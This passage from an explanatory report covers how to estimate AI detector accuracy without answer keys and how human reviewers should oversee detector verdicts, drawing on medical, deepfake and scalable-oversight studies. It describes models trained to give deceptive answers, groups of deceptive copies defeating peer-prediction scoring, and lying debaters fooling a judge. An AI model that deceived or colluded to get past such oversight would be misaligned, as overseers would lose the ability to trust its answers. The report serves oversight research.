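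The calculation also needs the base rate. If only 10% of the items were fake, all three covariances would shrink to 36% of their size, and someone who still assumed that half were fake would estimate the first detector's accuracy at 74% instead of 90%. The ranking of the three detectors would not change, because all their terms shrink by the same factor.

Most of the detectors must also beat chance. Three detectors that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as the three in the example, so the covariances alone cannot distinguish the two groups. This is a concern with new kinds of fake, because several detectors in earlier sections had AUCs below 0.5 on them.

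With more than three detectors, Parisi and colleagues fit all the covariances together and give the better detectors more weight in a combined vote. They simulated 100 classifiers with accuracies between 30% and 80%, each judging 600 items. The method ranked the best classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

### What happens when two detectors share mistakes

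Now suppose the first two detectors learned from the same collection of fakes and tend to fail on the same pictures. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10% × 20% = 2% of items, but suppose both are wrong on 7%. Each detector's accuracy is unchanged, but they now agree on 84% of items, so their covariance rises to 0.68. The estimate for the first detector becomes √(0.68 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.95, which means an estimated accuracy of about 98%.

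| Detector | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if the first two share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The first detector now appears to be wrong about 2% of the time, but its true error rate is 10%. The third, the only one whose errors are independent of the others, appears slightly less accurate than it is. A newsroom that weighted the detectors by these estimates would rely even more on the two that fail together.

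Three covariances are just enough to estimate three accuracies, so they can't also reveal the problem. A fourth detector makes a check possible. Four detectors can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of the two pairs' covariances. If all four detectors make independent errors, the three products should be equal. In this example, with a fourth detector that is 75% accurate, the product is 0.136 when the first detector is paired with the second, and 0.096 for each of the other two splits. The mismatch shows that some detectors share mistakes, but not whether they are the first and second or the third and fourth.

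Even this check can fail if all the detectors have the same fault. Suppose all four respond to heavy compression and not to fakery. Their covariances could fit the formula perfectly, but the estimates would measure how well they detect compression. Parisi and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which a "cartel" of classifiers aims at a target other than the truth. Their weighted vote can remove most of the influence of a small cartel whose target is unrelated to the truth, but not that of a large one. Classifiers can also make the same errors without colluding. When Parisi and colleagues ran 33 standard algorithms on 17 real datasets, many of the algorithms made identical errors on some of the datasets.

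### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared errors come from language models answering questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models and measured how much more their mistakes overlapped than their accuracy would produce by chance. The mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. AI judges also favoured models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

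Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, whichever company made them.

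Such overlap makes a panel of models much less informative than its size suggests. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

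Adding more similar models to the panel could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes reduced the panel's shortfall in accuracy by at most 11%. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings.

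The shared mistakes in the worked example give an error correlation of 0.42, which is close to Kohli's average, so the example is not extreme.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. For almost every question, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but there was no way to tell which one without an answer key.

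There is less evidence about detectors of fake media. In the test by Yu and colleagues, most detectors missed the same 222 fakes, which suggests a shared blind spot. But many of those detectors missed most fakes, so much of the overlap could be chance.

### Errors that contradictions can reveal

Some shared errors can be proved without knowing the correct answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

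The rate of shared errors is at least the proportion of such cases, and may be much higher. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. In many of the other cases, a model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks exactly like a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can count these errors without further assumptions.

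Dawid and Skene's method did not substitute for an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on the errors each pair shared. On a dataset of film reviews, about two thirds of the pairs shared more errors than their estimated limit, because the method counted agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim was true.

A newsroom can run a similar check on an image detector by submitting a picture and a mirrored copy. Either both are genuine or both are fake, so if the verdicts differ, one of them is wrong. The check won't catch a detector that labels both copies of a fake as genuine.

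### Looking for detectors that fail differently

A common way to seek independence is to use models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When the two models came from different families, the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

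A formula for the rate at which two judges are both wrong explains why the benefit was so small. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For the first two detectors in the example, this is 0.02 + 0.42 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.07. Reducing the correlation shrinks only the second term. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, about half the shared errors came from the first term, the overlap that chance alone would produce. A more accurate second judge reduces that overlap too, so it may help more than a judge from a different company.

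Classifiers trained on different data should help more than classifiers that merely come from different companies. Two companies may have trained their classifiers on the same public collection of fakes, and then both will probably struggle with generators that the collection leaves out.

The best option is to look for a different kind of signal. Veterinary researchers already choose tests this way. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* treats two antibody tests as dependent on each other, because both measure the same biological process, but as independent of tests that look for the bacterium in faeces. A second image classifier is like a second antibody test. A camera's sensor pattern, a signed record or a witness is more like a faecal test, and is more likely to separate items that the first detector confuses. In Mahran's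 theory, an added checker can help only by separating such items.

Different signals can still fail for the same reason. For example, heavy compression can damage a watermark, the sensor pattern and a generator's traces at once. Analysing heavily compressed files separately reduces this problem.

A newsroom that has some known fakes can measure the overlap directly. Suppose one detector misses 10% of 200 known fakes and another misses 20%. They should miss about 4 of the same fakes if their errors are independent, and about 14 if their errors overlap as much as in the example. The result is good evidence only for similar fakes, and the errors may overlap more on fakes that nobody has exposed.

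### Experts who can only rule things out

People can sometimes rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from these judgments. Their example is a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient but is sure that the problem is not in the heart.

Suppose a newsroom's system assigns each suspicious war video to one of five categories: camera footage, conventionally edited footage, AI-edited footage, fully AI-generated footage, or video game footage. For each video, the newsroom picks one category at random and asks a specialist in that category whether the video belongs to it. A gaming expert may be able to rule out every war game without knowing what the video is.

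If the answer is no, the newsroom checks whether the system had chosen that category. When the system is wrong, its answer is one of the four wrong categories, and the specialist has ruled out one of those four at random. The newsroom therefore catches a quarter of the system's errors on average. If the system's answer matches the ruled-out category for 6% of the videos, its true error rate is about 24%. With K categories, and a system that avoids the ruled-out category in a share q of cases, the formula is:

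accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2) = 4 × 0.94 − 3 = 76%

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer. Yin and colleagues calculate that it takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many "no" answers as full answers to get the same precision, or about five times as many in this example. A specialist's "yes" is a full answer, and the newsroom can combine it with the "no" answers.

Yin and colleagues tried this on a language model that sorted medical abstracts by disease. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4% using conventional labels, 68.8% using "no" answers alone, and 69.7% using the two combined, which gave less uncertainty than either. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the estimate was 10.8% using "no" answers, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and 19.4% using conventional labels.

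No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from the known right ones, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. Their reliability matters because the formula multiplies their mistakes too. If 2% of the rejections in the war video example were wrong, a perfect system would appear to be only 92% accurate.

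The newsroom also has to choose the specialist at random, because the formula would not hold if an editor sent each video to whoever seemed most relevant. The method cannot detect errors when the true explanation is missing from the list, and it gives an overall accuracy without identifying most of the wrong answers. It doesn't help when the only options are "real" and "fake", because ruling out "real" is the same as answering "fake".

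### Judging models by how well they predict each other

*Peer prediction* scores answers by how much they help predict what others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that anyone will say 4. A listener who cannot solve the puzzle can therefore work out who knows more by asking everyone to predict the others' answers.

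In the version for language models, a separate model, called the expert, makes the predictions instead of the participants. It estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without seeing a second participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the later probability minus the logarithm of the earlier one. If the second participant's answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the score is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69.

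In theory, no participant gains by being the only one to lie if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. Small experts also distinguished honest from deceptive participants over 100 times their size, while ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. This is probably because a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it depends heavily on the participants' answers.

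The scores are much less reliable for individual answers. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The last figure is discouraging because judging whether a news photograph is plausible often takes general knowledge.

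Peer prediction ranks participants but does not estimate their error rates, and a group of deceptive participants can defeat it. In one test with four copies of a model, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. A smaller expert resisted deception better, though its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

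Qiu and colleagues mostly used answers of 300 to 1,000 words, including the reasoning. A detector that returns only "fake" or "genuine" gives the expert far less information. If most of the models in a group mistake a new generator's videos for real footage, their answers will predict each other well, and a lone model that correctly answers "fake" without explaining why may get the lowest score.

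## Deciding what the human reviewer does

Once a newsroom or hospital has some idea of how often its detector is wrong, it has to decide what the reviewer should do with the verdicts. The reviewer could approve or reject every verdict, judge each item before seeing the verdict, handle only the doubtful cases, or look for outside evidence such as the original file. A reviewer who cannot see or hear what the detector responds to can do only some of these jobs well.

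### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a detector is right about 95% of items, and a reviewer who cannot tell which verdicts are wrong reverses 10% of them at random. Accuracy is then:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 5% = 86%

The error rate has nearly tripled, from 5% to 14%, because most of the reversed verdicts were right. If a reviewer reverses a share r of all verdicts, and the detector was wrong in a share w of those, accuracy changes by r × (2w − 1), so overriding helps only if the detector was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. To improve on this detector, the reviewer has to pick out a group of verdicts in which errors are at least ten times as common as usual.

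That takes strong evidence, because the odds that any one verdict is wrong are 1 to 19. The reviewer's own impression of the item needs a likelihood ratio above 19 against the verdict. The table shows how often reviewers of different ability would have such an impression. It uses the bell-curve model behind d′ and assumes that half the items are fake, that the detector is equally accurate on real and fake items, and that its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's.

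| Reviewer's d′ | Detector's errors corrected | Correct verdicts wrongly reversed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 95.0% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.7% | 97.9% |

Ordinary viewers had a d′ of around 1 on recent video, so they would do best to almost never overrule this detector. If the detector were right only 54% of the time on some kind of video, the odds would be close to even and a fairly weak impression would justify an override. The calculation also treats both errors as equally harmful. An editor who would rather delay 20 genuine pictures than publish one fake should require much weaker evidence to hold back a picture that the detector has cleared.

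People don't reliably reject the verdicts that are wrong. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, along with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants followed the accurate version more closely, but they departed most from its confident verdicts, especially accusations of lying. The researchers assigned confidence levels at random, so distrusting the confident verdicts was not a mistake in itself. Still, human involvement either made the results worse or left them no better. This was partly because participants overestimated their own ability, and Loconte and colleagues suggest that people also dislike calling someone a liar. A picture editor who has to tell a regular contributor that a photograph is fake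 might feel the same reluctance.

### Approving every verdict

The simplest arrangement is for a reviewer to sign off on each verdict. This takes little work, makes a named person responsible, and can catch blunders such as a verdict on the wrong file. Its main weakness is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

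| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The system was right 70% of the time, so the very experienced radiologists did about as well as they would have by copying it, and the others did worse. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and accepted many of the wrong ones.

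*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

Smaller results also support this. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave 19 out of 30 ratings of "unremarkable" without the AI and 7 out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 out of 30 in both cases.

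Missed cancers may be a bigger danger than false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly cleared the images. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A reviewer who is told there is nothing to find may stop searching before reaching evidence that the AI is wrong.

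All these readers were looking at images with signs that a trained person can see. A fact-checker reviewing a watermark verdict has no visible evidence to check it against. Without outside evidence, the fact-checker's best policy is to approve every verdict, and that approval should not count as a second check.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

If reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's verdict, the verdict cannot influence that answer. The newsroom also gets two separate answers on each item, which it can later score against the truth. However, this takes more time, and when the signal is invisible, the reviewer's first answer will be a guess.

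In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) used this arrangement with 9,492 people. The main test had 50 ten-second videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes. Viewers moved a slider to show how sure they were that a video was fake. They then saw the probability given by a model that had beaten 2,115 others in a competition, and could move the slider again.

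Even after seeing the model's prediction, the typical viewer did worse than the model alone. The 304 recruited viewers were right 66% of the time on their own and 73% with the prediction, while the model got 80% on the 50 videos that people watched. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports the 73% beside 65% for the model alone, which makes viewers and model together look most accurate, but the 65% comes from the competition's full set of 4,000 videos.

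Groh and colleagues found that after viewers had seen the model's predictions, their pooled answers were more accurate than either the people or the model alone. But wrong predictions often made people less accurate. Recruited viewers spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and only 3 seconds revising it, which is hardly enough time to look at the video again.

The model also made some errors that people could catch. It rated deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin only 2% and 8% likely to be fake, and 60% of recruited viewers did better than the model on videos of the two leaders. Viewers may have drawn on what they knew about the men, which they could not do with unknown actors.

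### When people and detectors do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was more accurate, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

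Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks, tested with the same experimental set-up, that help to explain the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | At least one right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is an upper limit, calculated from the two accuracies. If people and AI had failed on exactly the same items, combining them would have gained nothing. Working together could probably have raised accuracy on both tasks, but it did so only for the people classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. For the pair to do better than either alone, they have to fail on different items, and something has to show which one to believe when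 they disagree.

Face recognition fits this pattern. Algorithms are very good at it, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that people with AI help did not beat the AI alone in any of the earlier face-matching studies it discusses.

Phone videos are at the other extreme. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 detectors on face-swapped and genuine videos. One set came from YouTube, and for the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. Each person rated 60 of the 1,000 videos in a set, so every video got about six human ratings. In the table, "confidently wrong" means a score from 0 (real) to 1 (fake) missed the truth by more than 0.7.

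| Who decides | Accuracy, YouTube | Accuracy, phone | Confidently wrong, YouTube | Confidently wrong, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 74% | 78% | 19% | 17% |
| One detector | 61% | 54% | 28% | 32% |
| People's ratings pooled | 89% | 93% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Detectors' scores pooled | 87% | 61% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Both pools averaged | 94% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging people's pooled ratings with the detectors' pooled scores raised accuracy on the YouTube clips, where both did well and often failed on different videos. On phone videos, the average did no better than people's pooled ratings alone, and most of the improvement came from asking six people instead of one. None of the detectors had been trained on phone videos, so a detector that had might help more.

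The higher accuracy on the YouTube clips is better evidence that people and detectors complement each other than the disappearance of confident errors is. Averaging removes most such errors automatically, because the average of two scores can miss by more than 0.7 only if both miss by more than 0.4. Postiglione and colleagues also stress that no video produced a confident error from both pools, but on the YouTube clips the people's pool made 19 such errors and the detectors' pool made one, so even unrelated errors would almost never have coincided.

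A newsroom can measure how far a reviewer's errors overlap with a detector's on items whose authenticity is already known, as it would for two detectors. If each is often right where the other is wrong, a fixed rule such as averaging their judgements may work better than asking the reviewer to settle each disagreement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements are well documented.

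### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

A detector could decide the clear cases and leave the rest to a reviewer. This saves work and gives the reviewer more time for each item. In Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial, an AI score similarly decided whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

The arrangement increases errors if the reviewer is less accurate than the detector on the doubtful cases. In the toy watermark example, about 16% of squares score between 1 and 3. If the detector decides these with a cutoff of 2, it gets about 86% of them right, and its error rate over all squares is 2.3%. If a reviewer who can only guess decides them instead, about half of those verdicts are wrong and the overall error rate rises to 8%. The reviewer is worth consulting only if they are right on more than 86% of the doubtful squares, which are also the hardest to judge.

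The detector also has to identify which of its verdicts are doubtful. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, with people reviewing some of the answers. Two systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own, but to qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. Two equally accurate detectors could likewise need different amounts of human review.

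A deepfake detector's confidence may be a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. On the phone videos, Postiglione and colleagues found that the detectors' average confidence was 0.82 when they were right and 0.80 when they were wrong, compared with 0.90 and 0.77 for people. Picking out the detectors' least confident verdicts would therefore have caught few extra errors, while people's confidence was a more useful guide to their own errors.

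Selecting cases also changes the share of fakes the reviewer sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when triage gives them a list with more cancers than usual. A reviewer who sees only suspicious pictures may similarly call more of them fake. Some of that shift is justified, since more of the pictures are fake, but the reviewer's old error rates will no longer apply.

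### Looking for evidence elsewhere

When a reviewer cannot see the signal, their most useful job is to look for outside evidence, such as the original file, and to use the detector's verdicts to decide which items to investigate.

It also takes the most time. In the earlier newsroom example, a detector flags 95 fakes and 198 genuine pictures among 10,000. Investigating all 293 would take about 147 hours at half an hour each. If outside evidence settles 60% of the cases, fake and genuine alike, the newsroom can confirm 57 fakes and clear 119 genuine pictures. The other 117 remain unresolved, and about a third of them are fake. The newsroom can hold those back or say openly that it could not verify them, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess.

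A reviewer who investigates only flagged pictures will never examine the five fakes the detector missed, so the reviewer should sometimes also investigate cleared pictures, chosen at random. It may also help not to tell the person who phones the photographer what the verdict was, because someone who knows the verdict may stop at the first answer that fits it.

### Explanations the reviewer cannot check

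Vendors often add a heat map or a written explanation to help the reviewer judge a verdict. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and found that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people also learned the right answers, the pair did 0.30 better, though the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none randomly assigned people to get it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The result makes sense, though, because someone who learns which verdicts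 were wrong can notice what their explanations had in common.

Feedback also has limits. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged deepfake videos in two phases, with corrective feedback. Their accuracy on one collection rose from 59.5% to 68.2%, but they reversed 33% of their judgements on it, including some that had been right.

A heat map helps if it highlights something the reviewer can see, such as a hand with six fingers, but not if it highlights an invisible watermark. It could even mislead the reviewer by making the verdict look better supported than it is.

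The same distinction applies to written explanations, which are useful for oversight when they contain a claim that the reviewer can test by some other means. If a model rejects a picture because of a fact about the world, as Kimi did with the burning Hollywood sign, the reviewer can look that fact up. But a reviewer without the right software can't check a claim about "irregular frequency patterns in the background".

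A buyer can test whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong verdicts. The buyer collects right and wrong verdicts on items whose authenticity is already known, then asks reviewers to identify the wrong ones from the explanations. If reviewers do no better than chance, the explanations can't help them decide which verdicts to override, however convincing the explanations sound.

RSNA reports that Dratsch also proposed guarding against automation bias by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The pooled experiments provide only weak support for showing probabilities, and doing so would help little with detectors that are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Making reviewers feel accountable is worthwhile, but it cannot enable them to see a watermark.

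### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Relying on a detector could gradually make reviewers worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports that after clinics began using AI for some patients, the share of colonoscopies performed without AI in which their doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

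The cause is uncertain. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Heavier workloads might explain the decline. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call it hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may be putting their attention to better use elsewhere. Practising less becomes unsafe when the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs if the AI breaks down or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

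A later trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
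|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' results after AI were about the same as before. The experienced doctors' small drop could easily be chance, but the interval around it also includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were using AI on other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

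Fact-checkers cannot see watermarks, so they have no such skill to lose by relying on a detector. They could, however, get out of practice at tracing photographers and comparing locations if the detector usually settles the question first. The colonoscopy studies did not test that kind of skill, but a newsroom could easily guard against the risk by having reviewers investigate a few items each month without seeing the detector's verdict.

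### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some users. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

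The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain uses by police and courts, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

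Many authenticity detectors, such as those newsrooms use to check photographs, will fall outside the duty because their use is not on the high-risk list. The list does include AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which could cover a detector's verdict on a video. That reading is disputable, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal had a separate entry for police deepfake detectors and legislators removed it.

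A reviewer who cannot perceive the signal can still interpret the detector's output correctly by knowing its error rates on similar items, what a "not found" result does not rule out, and how common fakes are among the items submitted. The power to reverse a verdict is useful only if the reviewer also has the time and authority to look for outside evidence. To know when to stop the system, the reviewer needs regular tests on items whose authenticity is already known, because an individual verdict would not show that the detector had begun to fail.

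Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, even very experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that the bias can weaken radiologists' ability to oversee the AI. A police force that relied on an officer's signature under each verdict would struggle to show that its oversight was effective, unless the officer had other evidence to compare with the verdict.

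The Act normally requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. That makes sense for faces, because people can compare them. A second officer looking for an invisible watermark would add nothing, but one who obtained the original recording could settle whether a disputed copy is authentic.

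## Using other AI systems to make a verdict checkable

If a reviewer cannot find the original recording or a witness, another AI system might still help by pointing to a part of the case they can check. This is one of the main ideas in *scalable oversight*, research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI that outperforms them at a task. In this research, the *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides whether to accept a stronger system's answer.

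### A judge who sees only six pixels

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ran an early experiment that closely resembles the reviewer's problem, because the judge, a small neural network, could not see the picture in question. Two AI debaters saw the picture, which was a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both named their digit at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen four or six. They could reveal any pixels from the digit's bright strokes but could not alter them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

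The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few random bright pixels. The table shows how often the judge was right with random pixels and with pixels the debaters chose.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar that did not commit to a digit won if the judge chose any of the nine wrong ones. When the liar had to commit, Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits on each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. This kept the judge's task from becoming easier just because it had two digits to choose from instead of ten.

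Having to commit to an answer makes lying harder because the honest debater has only one lie to refute. If the image shows a 7 and the liar has said 1, the honest debater can reveal the left end of the top bar, where a 1 has no stroke, and the liar cannot then switch to a 2. The liar can also reveal only pixels from the 7, so it has to look for ones that happen to fit a 1 as well.

Some lies still worked. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, because an 8 has strokes almost everywhere that a 5 does. A dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke would have exposed the lie, but the rules allowed only bright ones.

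The approach depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments must test whether this holds in a given setting. They add that the evidence debaters reveal must not itself be a lie. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Invisible watermarks pose a further difficulty because a reviewer who sees one pixel of a watermarked sky learns nothing about the watermark, whereas the judge in the experiment knew what a bright pixel in the top left corner implied about whether the image showed a 7.

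### Debate, critiques and prover-verifier training

Debates in words narrow the disagreement step by step. One system gives an answer and the other attacks a single point in it. The first defends that point, the second attacks one part of the defence, and they continue until they reach something the judge can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The second then disputes a step that relies on a software library, saying that the version in use differs from the one in the documentation. The judge only has to look up the version number, not understand the whole program.

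AI-written critiques are a simpler method, in which one system lists the flaws it finds in an answer and a person decides which are real. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT. To train it, people inserted bugs into the code and wrote the comments a good reviewer would have made. They then compared several critiques of the same code, which was easy because they knew where the bugs were.

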